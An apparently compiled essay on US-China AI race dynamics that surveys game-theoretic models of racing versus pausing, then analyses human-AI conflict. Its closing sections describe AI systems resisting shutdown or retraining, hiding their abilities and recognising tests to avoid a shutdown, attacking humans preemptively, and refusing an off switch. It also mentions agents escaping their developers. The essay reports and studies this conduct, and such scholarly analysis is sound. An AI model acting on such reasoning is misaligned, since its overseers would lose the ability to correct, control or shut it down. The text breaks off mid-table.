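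Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Alibaba had promised that February to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Its American rivals Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. That averages about $163 billion per company, roughly nine times Alibaba's promised yearly average.

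Low spending by Chinese companies is ambiguous evidence, because American controls have made it hard for them to buy the best chips. Beijing's own choices are more revealing. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than China could previously buy, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected the next year or two of AI research to decide the balance of power would probably have taken every chip it could get. Chinese companies also give away most of their leading models, which helps them win users but doesn't fit with trying to keep a decisive technology to themselves.

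Beijing's calm about the American lead suggests the same. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a panel in Washington why this lead had not caused more trouble between the two countries. Krejsa thought Xi should find it "nearly intolerable" if he believed what American laboratories said about AI. Chinese leaders may not believe the laboratories, may believe them but expect to catch up, or may be reacting in secret.

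From the evidence, China looks more like a country competing hard in AI, with some companies openly seeking AGI, than one in a national sprint to superintelligence. This could change quickly. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* found a significant body of AGI-related work in Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022, spread across many researchers, so Beijing would not have to start from nothing. Even if China only wanted to keep up with American companies, it could end up close to superintelligence if those companies reached it.

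### How does Beijing read American intentions?

Chinese observers have less need to guess at American intentions, because American leaders often call their policy a race. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by announcing that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI. Transformer reports that the plan came out while Chinese and foreign experts were meeting in Shanghai. One Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

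In China-US Focus, the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying treats a series of American orders, going back to Trump's first term, as steps in a strategy to lead in AGI. But the 2019 order was about AI in general. Lu seems to read a plan for AGI into ordinary technology policy, much as Johnson does with Chinese documents.

In September 2026 a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). Other Chinese commentators see a commercial motive. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, said in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) that Anthropic wanted restrictions on Chinese companies to protect its own competitive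 position. *Global Times* is a state newspaper, so it is better evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear than of what its leaders privately think. But Xiao's suspicion is close to Ó hÉigeartaigh's, and Xiao is not simply hostile to the United States. Xiao's essay in a Tsinghua collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues describes AI safety as an area where the two countries still need to cooperate.

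Beijing may also think Washington is more united than it is. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, described victory as a world that runs on American technology, and another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. Selling chips and software to everyone is much less frightening than seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, but American officials call both a "race".

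### Would a Chinese lead be dangerous?

China could gain a dangerous lead even without trying to dominate anyone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away from the United States in AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026).

A few days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, even though his essay called for AI companies to slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his two reasons. He argued that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run risks of losing control that American companies are "carefully preventing". If those projects avoided such an accident, he wrote, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

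In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) estimates that an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and British and American government testers put China only four to eight months behind. Under his rule, the United States could not take an extra year unless it widened its lead or China slowed down too.

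Amodei's essay recommends both keeping export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and coordinating with China. It predicts that the controls and other measures would widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that these aims contradict each other. They do not strictly conflict, since a stronger American position might persuade China to negotiate. But if the Chinese government thought the offer of talks was a way to keep China behind, it would have good reason to refuse. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again supported both talks and export controls, and insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

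Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains what leading means. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories or power stations. A drone force depends on minerals, manufacturing and trained people as well as software. A Chinese model at the top of a ranking would matter much less than a Chinese cyberweapon that American systems could not detect or repair. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* adds that neither country is likely to pull far ahead while Chinese laboratories trail by only a few months.

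These objections apply most strongly to a small lead. Amodei also believes that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a small lead could grow quickly if that continued. His confidence in American caution is harder to defend. In the same essay, he describes the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and admits that similar but less serious incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

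Aschenbrenner argued more openly for competition in 2024. He claimed that a large American lead would leave time to spend on safety at the most dangerous moment, and that Washington could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Without such a lead, he argued, the Chinese Communist Party might use superintelligence to make its rule permanent.

Rendall and colleagues take the fear of permanent dictatorship seriously, but argue that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home. They also think the plan depends too heavily on China, which would have to refrain from attacking while the United States developed superintelligence, and then either accept American terms or lose a war with losses that Washington was willing to accept. The American government would also have to want the safety regime once it had won, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign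 that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be properly controlled.

A more limited approach is to worry about Chinese AI without treating AI development as a race. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises a report by Daniel Remler, who argues that Chinese models threaten American security however far behind they are, and that policymakers should measure what those models can do. A government that took this advice would know which dangers to defend against and have less reason to speed up every time the gap narrowed.

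### One act, two readings

Several things that Washington and Beijing have done since 2022 look defensive from one capital and hostile from the other.

| Act | Defensive reading | Hostile reading |
|---|---|---|
| American controls on advanced chips | They keep dangerous abilities away from a rival's armed forces | They hold back China's whole economy to preserve American dominance |
| American approval of H200 sales | Washington is easing the pressure | Washington wants China to stay dependent on American chips |
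| China's draft controls on AI exports | Beijing wants to prevent misuse and protect its inventions | Beijing is hiding its best work before a sprint |
| The American "Super Intelligence Force" | The government is preparing for dangerous AI | The government is organising a bid for superintelligence |

The loosening of chip controls shows how hard it is to reassure a rival. Rendall and colleagues treat the H200 decision as evidence that Washington has not consistently raced. But Sacks defended such sales by arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China more reason to make its own. A Chinese official who read that could reasonably see the offer as a trap, and Beijing's limits on imports fit this suspicion. In November 2026, the American rule on overseas data centres tightened the controls again.

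China's draft export controls, published on 16 October 2026, cover 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and does not restrict foreigners' access to Chinese models through websites and apps. Those exemptions make it more likely that the controls are defensive, because a country secretly preparing to race ahead would want to close the most open channels first. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best new models, that would be a sign of such preparation.

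The Washington Examiner reported on 4 October that President Trump had announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its name and leader could easily alarm Beijing. Three weeks earlier, Trump had called demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Yet the White House has also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which according to Amodei encourages AI companies to take steps similar to letting outside evaluators work inside them. Washington has set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, too. A Chinese analyst could cite the task force as evidence that Washington is racing or that it is being cautious, and would learn more from whether Clayton's staff spend their time inspecting American laboratories or helping them go faster.

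## When does fear of losing control favour restraint, and when racing?

Even if each government knew exactly what the other was doing, it would still have to weigh its fear of the rival, a reason to hurry, against its fear of losing control, a reason to slow down.

Since 2013 researchers have built several mathematical models of AI races that could end in catastrophe. In most of them, the relative size of the two fears determines whether states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races whatever the other does, or a trust dilemma, in which each holds back if it expects the other to. The models differ on how bad a catastrophe must be before fear of it restrains anyone, and in one of them this fear restrains nobody once a race is under way.

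### A simplified example

This example is simpler than the published models, but it shows how the two fears interact. Two equally capable states each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence. A state that pauses takes enough care that its own work adds no risk. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1 to a state, and losing without one is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states, whichever caused it.

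*C* therefore measures how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat. If *C* is 2, the drop from defeat to catastrophe is twice as large as the drop from victory to defeat. If a government thinks defeat is as bad as a catastrophe, its *C* is 0.

If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning in the end. A state that races alone is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe. Each state that races adds an independent 15% risk of catastrophe, so if both race, the chance of avoiding one is 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, and the risk is 27.75%.

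| Outcome for a state | Value | If *C* = 1 | If *C* = 2.5 | If *C* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| It pauses while its rival races | −0.15*C* | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| Both race | 0.36125 − 0.2775*C* | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.75 |

If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing when 0.5 > 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which means *C* > 0.35/0.15 ≈ 2.33. If its rival races, the state does better by pausing when −0.15*C* > 0.36125 − 0.2775*C*, which means *C* > 0.36125/0.1275 ≈ 2.83.

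Below 2.33, racing is the only stable outcome, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2.33 and 2.83, they are in a trust dilemma, where mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. Above 2.83, each state pauses whatever the other does, because joining the race would add more danger than the chance of winning would justify.

Within the middle range, the trust a state needs before it will pause falls quickly as its fear of catastrophe grows. At *C* = 2.4, it must be about 85% sure that its rival will also pause. At 2.5 the figure is 63%, and at 2.7 it is only 24%.

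Making defeat less terrible also favours restraint. Suppose the loser of a safe race keeps 0.3 instead of nothing. Mutual pausing is then worth 0.65 to each state, so it is stable when *C* is above (0.85 − 0.65)/0.15 = 1.33. If both race, each gets 0.7225 × 0.65 − 0.2775*C*, while a state that pauses against a racer gets 0.85 × 0.3 − 0.15*C*. Mutual racing is stable only when *C* is below (0.469625 − 0.255)/0.1275 = 1.68. A government could therefore make its rival more cautious about AI by convincing it that losing would be bearable, even without discussing safety.

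### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later researchers usually start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. Its AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's level of precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster.

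A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. These are the chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone's skill is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
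| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity and extra competitors raise the danger here, as expected, but the effect of information is more surprising. A team that does not know its own skill gets only a small and uncertain advantage by cutting its precautions. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut them, since it will probably lose otherwise. If everyone's skill is public, the danger comes from close races. A leader can take full precautions if it is far ahead, but has to cut them to stay in front of a close rival. When *e* is 1 and the leader's skill is only 0.3 above the runner-up's, the leader takes precautions of just 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

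When skill matters little and the teams are not very hostile, however, public information can be safer than private information, though total ignorance is still safest. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought ignorance was fairly realistic, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Today the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by a matter of months, and anyone can look up the gap, which is close to the worst case in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race.

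The result applies to information about how capable a rival is. Learning that a rival has slowed down is different, and the model gives no reason to think it would be dangerous. Each team also chooses its precautions only once, so it cannot respond to what it later learns.

The model also limits how much anyone can fear AI, because it assumes a disaster is never worse than the worst possible defeat. Two bitter enemies therefore effectively have a *C* of 0. Later models remove that limit.

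### Can one state make the world safer by holding back?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models two equal countries that each choose normal or accelerated development of AGI. The first to succeed gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss *c* from catastrophe, and the model sets no upper limit on *c*. A country that develops normally against an accelerating rival comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

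Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating alone then brings an extra 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If *c* is 2, both countries accelerate whatever the other does. If *c* is 3, they are in a trust dilemma.

In this model, mutual acceleration remains stable however large *c* becomes. Once one country accelerates, both bear the full cost, so the other gains no safety by holding back and might as well compete. The same happens in the simplified example if two racers together create a 15% risk, no more than one would alone. Racing against a racer is then worth 0.425 − 0.15*C* and pausing is worth −0.15*C*, so racing is better by 0.425 at every value of *C* and the upper threshold of 2.83 disappears.

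*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes this reasoning further by assuming that a race is already under way, so each state expects the other to deploy AGI if it does not. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, deploying it costs 1, it has an 80% chance of being safe, and each state would lose 50 in a catastrophe. The state that deploys first expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 − 1 = −3. The state that waits expects −10, because it bears the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Both therefore rush to deploy, even though both would be better off if neither did. The paper calls this set of conditions the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

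The two models seem to disagree about whether fear of catastrophe can restrain anyone because they describe different moments. Abraham and colleagues ask what states would do before a race begins, when each might still expect the other to hold back. In both models, fear of catastrophe can help prevent a race but does little to stop one that has already begun.

That pessimism depends on the assumption that one state's restraint does not reduce the danger if its rival continues. The assumption is reasonable if both are building nearly the same system and the first to finish ends the contest. It is less reasonable if each project could go wrong on its own, as two dangerous laboratories could.

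Sharing the prize would also eliminate the suicide region. If the loser were guaranteed half the benefits, nobody would have a reason to deploy first. In the example above, the loser's share would have to be about 48% to make states as cautious as their joint interest requires. The United States seems unlikely to promise China nearly half of the gains from American AGI, and China seems unlikely to believe such a promise.

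Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, in each of which AGI might or might not arrive, so states also care about what AI earns them before then. In the case where *c* is 2, accelerating brings a net gain of 0.4 if AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI arriving is 10% in each round, a state whose rival is developing normally does better to do the same, as long as normal development earns it at least 0.045 more per round than acceleration would. If the chance is 50%, normal development has to earn at least 0.4 more. Restraint is therefore easier when AGI seems far away, provided that normal development is at least slightly more profitable in the meantime.

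### When defeat looks as bad as catastrophe

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that people who want to race for superintelligence have, by their own assumptions, good reason to fear it. They want to race because they expect it to defeat any army, but a system that powerful would be a disaster if it escaped. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would also have to improve too fast for rivals to keep up, which would leave little time to develop new ways to control it. And if researchers did keep control, the few people in charge of it could use it against their own country's democracy.

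Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore the better choice for a state that sees only slightly more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same.

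The low figure comes mostly from the assumption that racing alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be 50% sure that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would make restraint the better choice. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons to think that an unopposed race would still be dangerous, but whether the right number is 2 or 9 depends on how likely those dangers are, and they take no position on how likely a state is to lose control.

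They also describe how a sensible government could go ahead despite a serious danger. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. American leaders who think these two outcomes are equally bad will choose the 10% risk.

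The decision depends on how bad defeat seems. Suppose the leaders were sure that China would keep control of its system, and ignored any gains from winning. If they thought Chinese dominance was half as bad as human extinction, the two risks would be equally bad. If they thought it was a tenth as bad, holding back would be like accepting a 2% risk of extinction instead of a 10% one, so they would wait. Rendall and colleagues think such reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

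In the example, the 20% chance is also fixed. If American restraint would reduce it to 5%, perhaps because Chinese leaders were racing mainly out of fear, the United States would do better to hold back even if its leaders thought Chinese dominance was as bad as extinction. A government will accept more risk the less it thinks its behaviour affects its rival's.

The two fears also partly cancel, because a rival that loses control of its AI cannot use it to dominate anyone. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a decisive advantage requires someone to remain in control of the leading systems, which an intelligence explosion makes less likely. A Chinese project could not both lose control of its AI and gain a decisive advantage from it, even if leaders elsewhere fear both outcomes. Those leaders' own project would also gain no such advantage if it lost control, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum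 modestly lower their estimate of what racing would gain, even against a rival that held back.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Philip Root of RAND adds sabotage to the choices open to the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each state does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. An agreement to limit AI's spread becomes possible only when he includes the risks to everyone that accumulate as AI advances, such as misuse and loss of control.

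Repetition makes matters worse in Root's model. Game theorists usually expect it to help, because players can punish cheating in later rounds. But this works only if the victim can still punish the cheat, which a sudden breakthrough in weapons might make impossible.

### A cautious leader and a desperate laggard

So far the two states have been equally capable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one to be ahead and argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's interest. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, but their model includes conditions under which a moratorium would fail.

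Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. The authors base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates vary widely. Four variables decide what the states do:

- *Δ*, the gap in capability between the leader and the laggard.
- *W*, the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*.
- *C*, the cost of a catastrophe.
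- *σ*, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, the more capable state is less sure to win.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*Δ*/*σ*</sup>). A state that races while the other pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. Putting equal states (*Δ* = 0) into the formulas gives these thresholds:

| Equal states | Only racing is stable if *C* is below | Only pausing is stable if *C* is above |
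|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Winner takes all, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Loser keeps 0.3, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

Uncertainty about how to build superintelligence encourages restraint because cutting corners is then less likely to win the race. A smaller prize for winning also encourages restraint, as in the simplified example.

The distance between 1.59 and 8.86 is much wider than between 2.33 and 2.83, although each racer's risk is 15% in both models. The reason is how much a state can reduce the danger by staying out of a race that its rival has joined:

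| | Risk if both race | Risk if only the rival races | *C* above which a state stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified example | 28% | 15% | 2.83 |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal states, *σ* = 0.1 | 15% | 12% | 8.86 |
| Abraham and colleagues | The same either way | The same either way | None |

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. A state that stays out of the race therefore lowers the risk by less than three percentage points, while giving up most of its chance of winning. It would need an extraordinary fear of catastrophe to stay out, but much less fear to keep a pause going once both sides had started one.

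A gap between the states creates a fourth possibility, besides a certain race, a certain pause and a trust dilemma. Suppose *Δ* is 0.2, *σ* is 0.1 and the winner takes all. If both states pause, the leader has an 88% chance of winning. If only the laggard races, its chance rises from 12% to 38%.

Now suppose *C* is 2. For the laggard, pausing is worth 0.12 and racing is worth 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2), or about 0.21, so it races. The leader could race too, which would restore its 88% chance of winning but make its own system dangerous. That is worth 0.45 to the leader, while pausing is worth 0.51, so it keeps pausing. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome, in which only the laggard races, Subversion. With these numbers, it occurs whenever *C* is between 1.35 and 3.56. Below that range both race, and above it both pause.

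The two states behave differently even though they fear catastrophe equally. The leader already has a good chance of winning safely, so it has a lot to lose from a catastrophe. The laggard expects to lose anyway, and a reckless attempt is its best chance of winning. A leader that slows down to set an example might therefore encourage its rival to speed up. Even so, the risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if the leader had raced too.

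The United States is ahead of China in AI, so if the model is right, a pause that suits Washington might not suit Beijing. To favour a pause, China would have to care much more about catastrophe, or much less about losing, than if the two countries were level.

Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a moratorium look limited at present, but argue that they are improving because people are becoming more afraid of losing control. They cite open letters from researchers, American opinion polls and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain in 2023. This is good evidence of growing concern, but weaker evidence that *C* is rising relative to the prize. People who become convinced that AI could destroy humanity will probably also find it more plausible that AI could defeat a rival. If both beliefs grow together, states could become more afraid without getting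 any closer to a pause.

### When the danger builds up over time

In a real race, states can watch each other and change speed in response. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this for two companies, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses its speed at every moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company racing at full speed. A disaster can happen only while the best AI is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both companies' profits.

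Suppose a company's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year when it races, and a racing rival lowers them by 10%. Suppose also that safety research advances at half racing speed. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both companies race, and by 5% if both slow to the safe speed, at which safety research keeps up. If the yearly risk of disaster from racing is constant and below 5%, the difference between these growth rates, the companies race. A company that slows alone gives up 10% a year, half the growth from its own progress, so if the risk is above 10%, slowing alone is worthwhile and permanent mutual racing is not stable. Between 5% and 10%, the companies may either race or keep to the safe speed, depending on what each expects of the other.

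Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. If it advances at 90% of racing speed, they fall to 1% and 2%, because developers lose so little by waiting for it. In this model, progress in safety mostly makes it easier for developers to wait, though people sometimes worry that it will make them feel free to hurry.

As in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard may race while the leader waits, but here this can end well. The leader slows down, the laggard catches up, and then both keep pace with safety research. The leader accepts the loss of its lead because it expects its rival to slow down too once they are level. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races as well. It will also refuse to wait if safety research is too far behind, since it would give up a lot during a long pause and remain exposed to danger from existing systems.

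Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. If a company can work in secret for a while before its rival notices, it can build a lead that the rival's response will not erase. Greater transparency therefore helps in their model, whereas it often hurts in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so knowing who is ahead only helps them decide when to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to each other's moves, so each has reason not to make a move that the other will see. States behave more like these companies, except perhaps near the end of a race, when there may be no time left to respond.

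### Testing the assumptions

Nearly all these models treat each side as a single player. But American AI comes from several competing companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. The American government might want to pause while its companies kept racing. Roussel and colleagues add that a government facing an election may prefer a quick success to a policy better for the country in the long run.

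In the models, the race also usually ends when one side wins. If the loser can copy the winner's system or build its own soon afterwards, as many analysts expect, winning is worth less and restraint is easier. But a race that continues after the first superintelligence gives the loser more chances to cause a catastrophe. A careful winner would then be safe only if it could stop its rival's project.

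Governments do not know each other's payoffs either. In the simplified example, a state with a *C* of 2.5 will pause only if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will too. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival's *C* is below 2.33, it will race, even if the rival's *C* is really 2.5 as well. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear spreads from a few aggressors to everyone in much the same way.

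People may not weigh risks as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people up for a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

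The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. A further analysis of 338 players showed that they were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though this result was statistically weaker. The researchers had not planned the analyses behind these two findings. The experiment also did not test fear of a shared catastrophe, because a setback hit only the player who had taken the risk. Still, the results suggest that people in a race may pay more attention to their opponent than to the size of the danger.

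Finally, most of the models assume that both sides agree about the risk, and the thresholds are very sensitive to the size of that risk. In the simplified example, if each racer adds a risk *r*, the lower threshold is 0.5/*r* − 1 and the upper one is 0.5/*r* − 0.5.

| Risk added by each racer | Only racing is stable if *C* is below | Only pausing is stable if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 9.5 |
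| 15% | 2.33 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 1.17 |

Suppose *C* is 4 for both the United States and China, but American leaders believe that each racer adds a 15% risk, while Chinese leaders believe each adds 5%. The United States then pauses and China races, each choosing regardless of what the other does. They disagree only about the size of the risk, a factual question that nobody can yet settle.

A different disagreement, over whose researchers are more careful, can turn fear of catastrophe into a reason to race. A state that thinks its own project is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to finish first, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls a "saviour premium". The premium equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in the two projects' chances of being safe. If a state thinks its own project has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's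 has 80%, and that the loss from a catastrophe would be ten times the value of AGI, the premium is as large as the value of AGI. The more such a state fears catastrophe, the harder it races. If its rival also thinks its own project is the safer one, both race hard to prevent the other from causing a catastrophe.

Amodei claims that American companies are carefully preventing accidents that Chinese projects would risk. His claim could support this kind of reasoning, although he wants companies to slow down. But in the simplified example, a state that races adds its own risk to its rival's, so even a very careful racer makes the world more dangerous. Racing can make the world safer only if the winner's success would stop the other project before it went wrong. A government that relies on the saviour premium therefore has to explain how it would stop its rival, and why the rival would not attack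 first.

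## Could fear drive humans and an AI system to attack each other?

Most models of AI races treat catastrophe as an accident that becomes more likely as states hurry, and the AI system in them never reacts to what people do. But a system that can plan might act first if it predicted that people would shut it down. Rendall and colleagues argue that if an AI were determined to resist people, they could stop it only before it became superintelligent, which gives both sides a reason to act early.

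Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that earlier writers neglected the danger that an AI might come to see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. They worried mainly about an AI that carries out its instructions in a harmful way nobody foresaw. Stephen Hawking compared people in that situation to ants whose anthill lies in the path of a hydroelectric project, run by an engineer who neither dislikes nor fears them. Preparing to shut the AI down quickly makes sense in Hawking's case, but in Totschnig's it could provoke the attack.

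### Why might the two sides fail to make a deal?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's theory of war to conflict between humans and AI systems. The analysis covers AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity and have goals that conflict with ours. Much weaker systems could not fight a war, and much stronger ones would have little need to bargain with us. AI systems could fight without a government of their own, either because identical copies could act together or because systems within a country could fight something like a civil war.

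Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. If both sides think they have an even chance of winning, each expects to get 40% by fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. But if each thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 56%, and no split can give both of them that much.

Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is especially likely between people and AI. A model's scores on question-answering tests are little evidence of its chance of winning a war. There has been no earlier war between people and AI to learn from, and familiar weapons may be useless, since a biological weapon cannot harm software. Developers cannot reliably see how a model reaches its decisions, and the model may behave differently in a situation unlike its training.

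Uncertainty about who would win could cause a war if the two sides estimate the odds differently, but not if they are equally unsure. Their estimates may differ because they analyse the same evidence in different ways or because one side bluffs. People may also be overconfident because they assume that AI will always be an obedient tool. If the winner of a war would get 80% of what is at stake, people who are certain they would win will offer the AI no more than 20%. The AI will accept only if it puts its own chance of winning at 25% or less. An AI that hides its abilities to avoid a shutdown would make people's overconfidence worse.

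People can run copies of an AI system in simulated crises and watch what it does, which states cannot do with their rivals. These simulations would make misjudgement less likely if models did not so often recognise tests.

Even if the two sides agreed about their relative strength today, the balance could soon change. More computing power and data make AI more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI may help improve itself. People would be the declining side and, like other declining powers, would have a reason to fight before they became too weak.

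An off switch shows why a compromise would be difficult. If an AI agrees to have one, it becomes weaker in every later dispute and has to rely on people's promise to save the switch for emergencies. If people give up the switch, they have to trust the AI to behave. Goldstein sees the same problem in any deal over whether an AI may improve itself, because even a limited right to do so would shift power towards the AI.

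### Why might the war have no limits?

States at war often respect limits, such as a border or the line between nuclear and other weapons. Schelling argued that such limits work because both sides can recognise them without discussing them. They also tend to be symmetrical, so a state may spare its enemy's cities in the hope of saving its own.

AI systems might have no cities or civilians to spare. Their data centres may stand inside human cities, so an attack on the AI could kill many people. Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a trust dilemma:

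| | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight a limited war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **Fight a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will too. That much confidence may be hard to reach without familiar limits to rely on.

Goldstein suggests creating symmetry between humans and AI systems in advance. People could give AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publish a list that matches each human city with a group of computers they would destroy in retaliation for an attack on it. The threat would be weaker than it looks if the AI kept copies of itself elsewhere, although the copies would still need chips to run on.

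### Why current law might encourage an attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that existing law makes conflict more likely. The company that built an AI system owns it and may delete or retrain it at will. The company has good reason to do so even if the system is only partly misaligned, meaning that some of its goals differ from the company's. If 40% of the system's goals overlap with the company's, a replacement with an 80% overlap would be much more valuable.

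If the AI resisted being replaced, the police and the government would probably side with the company. An AI that expected this would have reason to disable everyone who might intervene, not just the company. The company would get most of the benefit of replacing the AI, while the public would share the risk of retaliation. Each side would also want its attack to leave the other unable to strike back.

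Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these payoffs, listing the AI's first. An "attack" by humans includes shutting the system down or changing its goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
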